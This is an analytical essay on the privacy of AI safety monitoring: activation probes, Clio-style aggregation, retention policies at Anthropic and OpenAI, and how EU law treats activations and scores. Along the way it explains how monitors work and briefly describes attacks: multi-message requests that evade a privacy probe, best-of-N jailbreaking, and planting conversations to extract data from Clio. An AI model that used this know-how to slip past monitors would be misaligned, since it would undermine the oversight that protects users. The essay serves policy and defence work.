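Raw activations are an awkward case for the theory. Nissenbaum (2019) observes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that bare GPS coordinates can escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. A list of 5,120 numbers seems even more meaningless, and an engineer might see no harm in sending it to a contractor, but it becomes health information once someone with a decoder turns it into "the user is pregnant". It would be safer to judge a transfer of activations by what the recipient could extract from them.

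### A probe that enforces privacy rules

Contextual integrity can also tell a probe what to detect. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, consider an AI agent that has access to someone's private records, such as an insurance customer's policy and diagnosis. An insurance agent may need the policy details to process a claim, but may have no right to see information meant for the customer's doctor. They express such rules as a function:

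ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if the agent may reveal attribute a to someone in role ρ, and 0 if it may not

The probe then estimates whether the person asking is trying to obtain something they should not have. For single messages, it is a linear probe on the last token. An attacker may also spread a request over several messages that look harmless separately, so a second version adds up how the activation changes after each message:

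C_t = w·(h_1 − h_0) + w·(h_2 − h_1) + … + w·(h_t − h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the activation after message t, h_0 is the activation before the first message, and w is the probe's weights. If w·h goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 1.1 and then 1.9, the changes are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and their total, C_3, is 1.7. The agent stops if the total exceeds a threshold.

In simulated insurance conversations with Qwen 2.5 32B, this probe caught every attack. Llama Guard 4, a text monitor from Meta, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation, even though it had been given the privacy rules. The test used only a few dozen conversations of each kind. Das and Fioretto also found that the direction w differs between settings, so a probe trained for insurance may not work for an assistant that manages a calendar.

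NeuroFilter protects the privacy of people in the records by judging whoever requests the information. In training, a request counts as a violation if it seeks forbidden information, even if the agent would have refused it. The score therefore describes the person asking, and the software acts on it by refusing to answer. A new employee who doesn't know the rules could receive the same score as a thief. If the operator keeps that score with the employee's name, a tool built to protect privacy also produces a record of the employee's supposed intentions.

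### Scoring without storing anything

An operator can avoid keeping a record by calculating the score in memory, using it and then deleting both the score and the activations. This is simple when a probe checks a single message. Monitoring a whole conversation seems to require more storage, and NeuroFilter keeps an activation from one message to the next for this reason. But its formula doesn't require this, because the terms in the middle cancel:

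C_t = w·h_t − w·h_0

In the example above, 1.9 − 0.2 gives the same 1.7. The operator only has to store w·h_0 and can delete each activation as soon as the software has scored it. This works because the score is a plain sum, and it would not work for a probe with a recurrent memory, such as Iris.

Deleting all records makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic used Clio to compare its safety classifiers' flags with a second model's assessment of the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, people asking security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. Without any record of the flags, Anthropic could not have made this comparison, and a user challenging a refusal would have no evidence.

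An operator could instead store a small random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to it, and keep only totals for everyone else. This would reveal common mistakes but might miss ones that affect a small group.

### How much a score can reveal

If the operator does store something, it can limit how much information the record contains. A score stored in 8 bits has 2⁸ = 256 possible values. If X is the conversation and S is the score, then:

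I(X; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ 256 = 8 bits

H(S) is the entropy of the score, the average amount of information in it. One such score can reveal at most 8 bits about the conversation, whatever the probe detects.

The limit rises quickly if the operator keeps more scores. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 per-token scores, which can contain up to 8,000 bits. The text might be 4,000 characters long, and good compression reduces English to roughly one bit per character, or 4,000 bits. The scores could therefore, in principle, hold the whole conversation. In practice they would hold much less, because neighbouring scores tend to be similar and most are close to zero.

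Keeping one score per conversation is much safer, but the scores still accumulate if the operator links them to an account. Someone who has 20 conversations a day produces 7,300 scores a year, which can hold up to 58,400 bits. The sequence could show when the person's distress began and whether it was getting worse.

Counting bits also says nothing about how sensitive the information is. Suppose a service stores a single bit for each user, where 1 means "suicidal", and sets it to 1 for one user in a thousand. The average information per user is:

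H = −0.001 × log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

The bit carries little information on average because it is almost always 0. But for the one person in a thousand whose bit is 1, it could affect a job application or a child custody dispute, even if the probe was wrong. Storing fewer bits makes it harder to reconstruct what someone wrote, but a sensitive label can still harm them.

### Combining many users' conversations

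Another way to keep monitoring results separate from individual users is to publish only results about groups, as Clio does with text. A model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again with the instruction to omit private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions.

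This makes it possible to study even users' feelings without recording how each individual felt. Researchers at the University of Oxford used the tool on a sample of about 250,000 conversations and found, for example, that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. These results are information about people, but they don't show how any particular user felt.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it removes two of these protections, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets employees link the results to individual accounts (Tamkin and colleagues). Only a few authorised staff can see the results. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

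Anthropic could not have identified which accounts to remove from a group total alone. Aggregation therefore suits research and measuring how often a model misbehaves, but not enforcement against individuals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes automatic anonymisation only for research and the study of overall product use.

Even research results can leak information about individuals. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations. They tried to discover the diseases in 100 invented medical chats they had mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the disease in 39% of cases when Clio used Claude models, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without Clio.

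The attack worked much less often on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease from only 2% of the chats, but every answer it gave was correct, so the size of the dataset would not have protected the people in those chats.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, since outsiders would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was taking place or what its research question was. For the 2026 research programme, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the system to outside researchers gives more people a motive to attack and some knowledge of a study's design. Neither the audit nor Anthropic's description of the risks covers the company's internal use of the tool,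 where it can link safety results to accounts.

Readers can also undo some of the protection with simple arithmetic. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations for which the published figures show 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration. The software hides the third category because it is too small, but the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person.

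*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee by applying differential privacy to the published results. The method adds the protection when it groups conversations and selects keywords, so the guarantee does not depend on a language model's ability to recognise private details, as Clio's privacy protection does. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google applied this approach to its users' prompts for creating and editing images.

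The guarantee covers individual conversations, so it weakens for people who return to the same subject. If ε is the limit for one conversation, the limit for ten together is 10ε. With ε = 1, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten can change it by up to 22,000. An operator can avoid this by including only one conversation from each user.

Differential privacy is more likely to work for totals across many conversations than for activation logs, where the noise made the activations useless before it stopped attackers. A total over a million conversations is still useful with a little noise added. The same approach would suit a deception probe, because its operator mostly needs to know how often the model lies.

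### Removing a trait before storage

An operator that wants to keep activations could try to delete particular facts from them first. If a linear probe with weights w can estimate the user's age, the operator can remove the part of each activation that the probe uses:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Once the probe's direction is removed, w·h′ is always zero, so the probe gives everyone the same score. For example, suppose an older user's activation is (3, 1), a younger user's is (0, 0), and the age probe's weights are (1, 1). Before the removal, w·h is 4 for the older user and 0 for the younger one. The removal changes the older user's activation to (1, −1) and leaves the younger user's at (0, 0), so w·h′ is 0 for both.

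But a new probe with weights (1, −1) gives totals of 2 and 0, which still distinguish the two users. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and many combinations of them can reveal the same fact. This happened in the research on harmful intent described earlier, where removing one direction left another, nearly perpendicular one intact.

The operator could keep training new age probes and removing their directions until no linear probe can detect age. A more complex probe might still detect it, and each removal could also delete information that the safety monitor needs. Age and distress affect how people write in so many ways that removing every trace of them would probably leave little useful information.

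Removing one trait does not hide other facts or the words themselves. Bell's attacker could ignore the directions with the most noise and still identify every passage, which suggests that deleting a few directions would not stop an attacker from recovering the text. Trait removal might stop an employee from casually running an existing age probe on a log, but it should not be treated as anonymisation.

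### Running the monitor on secure hardware

A provider could run the model and the probe in the kind of confidential virtual machine that Dong and colleagues recommend, and let only the reply and any flag leave its protected memory.

The machine's processor can also prove which software it is running, which is called remote attestation. It calculates and signs a hash of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. If the provider publishes the hash of the approved software and probe, a user's app can check that the signed hash matches before it sends a message. This is the only measure discussed here that would reveal that an operator had secretly replaced a probe.

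However, a hash does not show what the probe detects. An independent auditor would have to test the probe to check that, for instance, one meant to detect hacking does not also respond to the user's nationality. The auditor would probably have to do this in confidence, because publishing the probe would help attackers practise evading it. The auditor would also have to check what the software sends out, because a program that exports every activation can have a valid hash too.

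Secure hardware suits the deception probe because only a daily count has to leave the protected memory. A misuse monitor that reports accounts would still send out a flag about a named person, and the hardware cannot control who reads that flag or how long they keep it.

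## Who may keep and see monitoring records, and for how long

Providers' own policies determine most of what happens to monitoring records. Anthropic's policies let it keep a flagged conversation's safety score five years longer than the conversation itself. Large businesses have obtained tighter limits, while people with personal accounts have to accept the standard terms.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep each record

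Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* set out the rules for personal accounts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's data-controls documentation set out the rules for the many businesses that instead connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface).

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
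| Personal chats | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days |
| Flagged personal chats | Up to 2 years | No fixed period, but longer than usual if security or the law requires it |
| Safety scores for flagged personal chats | Up to 7 years | Not covered in the ChatGPT guide |
| Text sent through the API | Not kept by default, but 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
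| Flagged text sent through the API | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Safety scores for API traffic | Kept even under zero retention, with no period given | Up to 30 days in the same logs, with the same exceptions |

Anthropic applies the periods of two and seven years to flagged chats in its workplace products too.

Google and Microsoft have had comparable rules. In 2025, Google kept human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted them. Microsoft could keep text from its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

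Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic kept safety scores for seven years across all products, whether or not a conversation was flagged. The seven-year period now applies only to flagged conversations, which protects most users but does little for those whom the software flags by mistake.

Suppose the software wrongly flags a Dungeons & Dragons player, as Anthropic's classifiers have done. The company deletes the conversation after two years but may keep the software's score for another five. Once the conversation is gone, nobody can check the flag, and the player has no evidence that it was wrong.

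Such records can build up. In the earlier example, someone with 20 conversations a day was falsely flagged about seven times a year. After seven years, a provider with that error rate and Anthropic's retention periods could hold scores from about 51 false flags, but the conversation text for only the latest 15.

Deleting the text before the scores makes some sense for privacy, because the text reveals far more. The scores also help a provider recognise someone who breaks its rules again years later. A provider could keep these benefits and avoid most of the harm by checking each flag before the text expires and deleting the scores that prove wrong. Employees would have to read more conversations to do this, so a second model might be better for checking most flags.

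Users can also lengthen the retention periods without meaning to. If they let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it keeps the related data for five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training runs but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

### What zero data retention leaves out

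Under a zero-retention agreement, a provider deletes a customer's prompts and the model's replies once the model has answered, but it may still keep what its monitors derived from them. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, not only for flagged conversations, so that it can enforce its usage policy. It may also keep the text of conversations its systems flag.

OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain both "customer content", such as prompts, and data derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. Zero retention keeps customer content out of the logs, but OpenAI does not say in its terms whether it also keeps out the derived data.

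If a lawyer asks a model about a client accused of money laundering, a high score for financial crime might remain beside the law firm's name after the question is deleted. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises business customers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals, as well as prompts and replies.

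People with personal accounts cannot get zero data retention. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans from it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI never offered it on the equivalent ChatGPT plans.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers who wanted its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A monitor that deleted everything after checking each request could not connect the attempts.

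A history of scores might be enough to catch that attack, since hundreds of near-misses from one account would stand out even without the text. But The Next Web describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research and together suggest an attempted cyberattack. A system would probably need the content of the requests to notice the pattern.

Many businesses objected to the rule. According to Willing, companies including Microsoft restricted their staff's use of the models, and firms in finance, healthcare and law could not adopt them. Anthropic responded in September with a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The alerts go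 to the customer, whose staff review them.

Anthropic developed this system with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of large US banks. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, said the eight had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's announcement lists banks, retailers and software companies among those it consulted, but no group that represents employees or consumers.

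The headline of Willing's article overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days, which now also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business purposes with zero retention until the new system is ready, but Anthropic may withdraw that option.

OpenAI has several arrangements for business customers, which differ mainly in where the text goes and who can read it.

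| OpenAI's arrangement | What happens to the text | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI keeps it out of its abuse logs, but some features may still store it | The customer, for features that store it |
| Zero Data Retention | OpenAI also switches off storage in its main text features | Nobody at OpenAI |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | It stays in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems check it | The customer |
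| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI stores it in encrypted logs | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires human review |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |

All these arrangements make the exception described earlier for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI can also move a customer from zero retention to either of the last two arrangements for particular models. It may impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity". It promises to tell the customer in writing beforehand, but doesn't promise to tell the people who use the customer's product.

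Customer-held encryption keys limit who can read stored text, but they do not prevent monitoring. The provider still runs the model, so it computes the activations and can run probes on them. A bank that holds its own keys would still have to trust the provider about what those probes detect and what happens to their scores.

### No stated rule for activations

Anthropic has retention pages for personal accounts, zero-retention customers and its most capable models, and OpenAI has a guide to ChatGPT retention. None of these documents mentions activations or probes, so users cannot learn from them whether either company keeps activations.

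Both companies do have rules for the key-value cache. OpenAI keeps it for at most 24 hours, as mentioned earlier, while Anthropic holds it only in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires.

It is unclear whether activations from a flagged conversation would fall under Anthropic's two-year retention limit, its seven-year limit or neither, because they are not prompts, replies or safety scores. The company defines zero retention as not storing "customer prompts or responses". Read literally, this definition would allow it to store activations, even though an attacker with the model could reconstruct the prompt from them.

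Anthropic also promises to retain only what a feature technically needs, which would count against such a reading. But a rule that explicitly covered activations would be much clearer. Nikolaou and colleagues think activations deserve the same protection as text, which suggests a rule of deleting them no later than the text.

The final score in Constitutional Classifiers++ combines a probe's score with a text classifier's. If Anthropic stores that final score, it probably counts as a safety classification score, so the model's activations during a user's conversation could influence a record kept for seven years.

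### Staff and contractors

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations that the company keeps under its 30-day rule. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can gain access to it, and the software records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot change.

Anthropic makes these promises to organisations that previously had zero retention, not to people with personal accounts. Customers can also ask for a record of who has opened their data, which lets someone outside Anthropic check that the rules work.

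Staff may also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate the replies so that OpenAI can, for instance, make the chatbot less likely to flatter people. Some see whole conversations, including sensitive personal details. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens.

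The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first. But OpenAI warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors can also see a summary of the user's saved memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

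This summary could affect the user's privacy more than the missing username does. In the study of ChatGPT's memory described earlier, about half of the saved notes contained psychological assessments or observations. If the summary draws on such notes, a contractor rating an answer about recipes might also read a guess about the user's state of mind.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review. OpenAI replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so only for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers first. Google shows a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats.

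Strict access rules for monitoring logs therefore only partly protect users. A company could require special approval to open a flagged conversation and still let a contractor read the same text to judge its tone.

### Employers

An employer can hold more detailed records of its staff's AI use than the provider's safety team does. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation records of its use of Claude. By default, these include transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers in Claude Code and in Cowork, an app for office tasks. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years, compared with two years for a flagged chat from a personal account. The employer can set a shorter period, and the system does not capture local sessions under zero retention.

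In November 2026, Anthropic also introduced Smart Reports, which summarise how a team uses Claude and what work it gets done. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, reports that managers can sort the results by the cost and output of the AI use. Anthropic says the system anonymises the sessions, but Wilkins doubts this will work well in practice.

Anonymity is hard to achieve in a small team. If only one of four people handles payroll, a summary of questions about payroll identifies that person even if it omits their name. A minimum team size for such summaries would help, like the minimum group sizes in Clio.

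These reports come from the text of employees' sessions, not from probes, but an activation monitor's alerts could reach the same managers. Anthropic's new safeguards send alerts to the customer's staff for review, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. This suits a bank, whose reviewers may already be cleared to see confidential records, but the bank's employees still face the problem described earlier, that their employer sees the full alert.

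An employer could reduce this risk by sending alerts only to its security team and barring managers from using them in performance reviews. The provider cannot easily enforce these restrictions once an alert leaves its systems.

### Courts

A court can override a provider's deletion policy. In 2025 the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, asked a US court to make OpenAI preserve its users' conversations in case they contained evidence. The resulting order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and most API traffic, including chats users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI gives its side in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

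The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI argued that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy promises. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still held some data dating from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team could open this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

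OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not handing over that data at the time. But in a separate ruling, the court ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit.

A court could make a similar order for scores or activation logs if they were relevant to a case. The 2025 order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. Anthropic, for one, keeps classifier results even for zero-retention customers, so an order covering those results might affect them. Litigants could also request a score at any time during a seven-year retention period.

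### Police

A provider can also report a user to the police on its own initiative. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

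Canadian ministers criticised that decision. OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

The case strongly supports acting on flags, but a lower threshold would also bring more innocent people to the attention of the police. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, a monitor with a second automated check still flagged 100 harmless conversations and 84 harmful ones. If the provider reported them all, most of the reports would be false. Human review before a report is therefore worth the loss of privacy, at least where a false report could send police to someone's home.

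It also shows why a provider might want to keep some records for longer than 30 days. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If OpenAI had deleted everything about the account after a month, it would have had little to give investigators, and the public could not have examined its decision.

### Outside auditors

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a model's internals, including its weights and activations. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies may miss problems that deeper access would reveal. They accept that such access could leak information, and suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards.

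OpenAI started a version of this in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and publication rules. Conflicts are a practical concern because Goodfire also builds probes for paying customers such as Rakuten.

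Working on site makes it harder for an auditor to take copies of activations away and later reconstruct the prompts from them. The auditor can still read private material during the visit, so the choice of data matters too. Invented conversations are enough to check what a probe responds to. The auditor needs real traffic to measure how often the probe wrongly flags real users, but conversations from people who have agreed to this use might be enough.

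An auditor may be able to check whether a provider keeps its retention promises without reading users' conversations. The provider could plant test conversations, and the auditor could search for their text, scores and activations after the deletion date.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that automatically record events throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

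The high-risk category covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products. A chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful or popular. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants would therefore have to keep logs, but nobody would have to keep them just because someone asked the same model for a recipe.

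The rules were due to apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

None of the three articles requires anyone to log activations. Article 12 covers the logging of events, and it sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For a hiring system, a record of the time, the application, the ranking and any error would probably be enough, with no activations stored.

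If a probe flagged and stopped the hiring system because it was about to reject someone for their age, the flag could well count as an event that helps to identify a risk. The company would then have to keep the flag for at least six months, although data-protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. So immediate deletion, which protects privacy best in an ordinary chatbot, might be unlawful here.

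### Proposed limits on keeping and using records

Researchers and providers have suggested or adopted several further rules. The table sets them beside the main difficulty with each.

| Rule | Who supports or applies it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate periods for each kind of record | Anthropic, for flagged text and scores | Scores can outlast the text needed to check them |
| Logs of who opens a record | Anthropic, for business data under its 30-day rule | Someone independent has to read the logs |
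| Approval by two people | No commitment in Anthropic's 30-day rule | It slows down urgent investigations |
| No secondary use | Anthropic, which promises not to train on retained API data without permission | Companies can define the original purpose broadly |
| Deletion on request | Anthropic and OpenAI, for ordinary chats | An attacker could ask for evidence to be deleted |
| Disclosure of what probes detect | Khatri, in advice to operators | Too much detail could help attackers |

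The main argument against short retention periods is that investigators and auditors often start work late. Anthropic argues that it has to store data long enough to connect activity across sessions and accounts. That is a good reason to keep data for some weeks while its systems search for patterns. It does not by itself explain why a wrongly flagged conversation should be kept for two years, or its score for seven.

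A provider could meet much of this need without keeping everything by setting a separate retention period for each kind of record. It could delete activations as soon as the probe has scored them, delete unflagged scores within days, and keep flagged text for 30 days, extending this only for cases that a reviewer has confirmed. If police, a court or an auditor needed a particular record for longer, the provider could preserve that record without changing the general deletion schedule.

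Requiring two people to approve access would help most with activation logs and flagged conversations, where a single curious or dishonest employee could do the most harm. Anthropic's tamper-proof log can reveal such an employee afterwards, but a second approval could prevent the access. In an emergency, a provider could let one person open the record and require the second to review the decision within a day.

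A ban on secondary use would have to apply when the same team uses the data for a new purpose, as well as when another department uses it. In the earlier example, activations kept to investigate hacking were later searched for pregnant users, and that data might never have left the safety team. The access log would therefore need to record what each person searched for, as well as who opened the data.

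Deletion on request works least well for flags, because someone planning an attack could erase the evidence after each attempt. Providers therefore have reason to refuse some requests. But a person with a false flag has good reason to ask for its removal, and a provider could let users challenge a flag while the flagged text still exists. For that, the provider would have to tell users about the flag. Wrongly flagged users would welcome the notice, but attackers could exploit it. Delaying it by a few weeks would give investigators time to act first.

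Disclosure raises a similar but milder conflict. A provider could publish a list of the properties its probes detect, such as hacking or distress, with the retention period for each score, and keep the probes' weights and thresholds secret. Attackers would learn little from the list because they already expect a provider to look for hacking, but users would learn considerably more if it included "age" or "emotional state".

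## When activations and scores count as personal data in EU law

Providers themselves chose most of the retention rules described so far. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the records companies keep about them, but only if those records are personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This clearly covers a flag on a named person's account but not a daily count of the model's deceptive responses. An activation log without names, or a score stored beside a random code, is harder to classify.

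The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the definition of personal data in cases about residence permits, website visitors, an accountancy exam and a failed bank. None of these cases concerned AI, but together they cover every part of the definition.

### What counts as information

The CJEU broadly interprets the phrase "any information" in the definition of personal data. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), it repeated that the phrase covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A probe's prediction that a user is pregnant can therefore be personal data even if it is wrong.

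Data can be personal in any format. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read its contents directly. The same reasoning applies to an activation vector of 5,120 numbers.

### When information relates to a person

In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal memos in which officials explained the proposed decisions. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in a memo were personal data, but the official's legal analysis was not. The analysis showed how the authority had applied the law, and an applicant could not check it for accuracy the way they could a date of birth.

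*Nowak* (2017) set out a broader test, under which information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The comments described Nowak's performance, the examiner wrote them to assess him, and they could affect his career. They also related to the examiner, whose opinion they expressed. The exam questions, however, were not Nowak's personal data.

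*Nowak* seems a closer precedent for misuse scores than *YS*, which a provider might cite to argue that a score only records how it applied its usage policy to a conversation. A score of 0.93 for cyber misuse is like an exam mark, because it rates what one person wrote and the provider may use it to refuse a request or close an account. The usage policy and the probe's weights are more like the exam questions, so a user could not claim them as personal data. A written explanation may contain both personal data and other material. "The user asked for code to lock other people's files" relates to the user, but a general sentence about which security research the policy allows does not.

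A deception score that the provider uses only to retrain the model probably doesn't relate to the user, but an entry such as "gave in to the user's hint" does, because it also describes what the user did.

*EDPS v SRB* made the test easier to meet for people's own words. After the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had Spain's Banco Popular sold in 2017, it invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. A lower court ruled that no one could classify these comments as personal data without first examining their content, purpose and effect. The CJEU disagreed, holding that a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and so is necessarily linked to that person.

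If a prompt contains the user's opinion, no further analysis is needed to show that it relates to the user. It may also relate to someone else. If a user describes their mother's dementia, a stored summary of the conversation contains information about the mother, who may never have used a chatbot.

### When a person is identifiable

*Breyer* (2016) concerned German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Many of these addresses change from one connection to the next, so a website operator cannot tell whose address it has, but the visitor's internet provider can. The Court held that such an address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack.

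Data can therefore be personal even when the information needed to identify someone is split between two organisations, but only if the means of combining that information is reasonably likely to be used. The Court does not count a means if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

*EDPS v SRB* applied this approach to pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with additional information kept separately. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Each comment had a random 33-digit code in place of a name, and only the SRB could link the codes to the people who wrote the comments. The SRB had also merged identical comments, so Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made the same point.

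The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that pseudonymised data are always personal data, for everyone who holds them. The CJEU rejected this. The comments were personal data for the SRB because it had the key. For Deloitte, they might not be, on two conditions:

- Deloitte could not undo the safeguards while it controlled the data.
- Deloitte could not identify the authors in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other information.

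The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The dispute was about whether the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments, and that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them. The case arose under the separate data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court stressed that this regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

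### Records in the provider's hands

Most monitoring records are personal data for the provider, because its software usually stores each score with a conversation identifier and its account database shows whose conversation it was. Moving the scores to a separate database under random codes improves security, but they remain personal data as long as the provider keeps the key that links the codes to users.

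Letting people use a chatbot without logging in does not necessarily avoid this. The provider may still have their IP addresses, which are personal data under *Breyer* if the provider has a lawful way to find out who was using them.

When a clinic uses the provider's model, the account is in the name of the clinic, which is not a natural person. But a "high-stakes" score for the chest-pain question relates to the patient, and the clinic knows who that is, so the score is personal data for the clinic. For the provider, that depends on whether the messages themselves identify the patient and whether the provider could realistically and lawfully get the name from the clinic.

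If the provider permanently deletes every link between a score and a conversation, the score will usually stop being personal data, because a number such as 0.93 doesn't identify anyone by itself.

### Records in an auditor's hands

Suppose an auditor receives records of 1,000 conversations, each labelled with a random code, and has no access to account data. The table shows how the CJEU's test applies to each kind of record.

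| Record | Provider with account data | Auditor without account data |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token | Personal data | Personal data if the auditor can realistically recover text that identifies someone |
| One last-token activation | Personal data | Probably not, unless the auditor can guess an identifying text and check it |
| Text summary | Personal data | Depends on the details in the summary |
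| Score | Personal data | Probably not |
| Flag with an exact time | Personal data | Probably not, unless the auditor can match the time to other records |
| Daily count of flags | Not personal data, unless the group is very small | The same |

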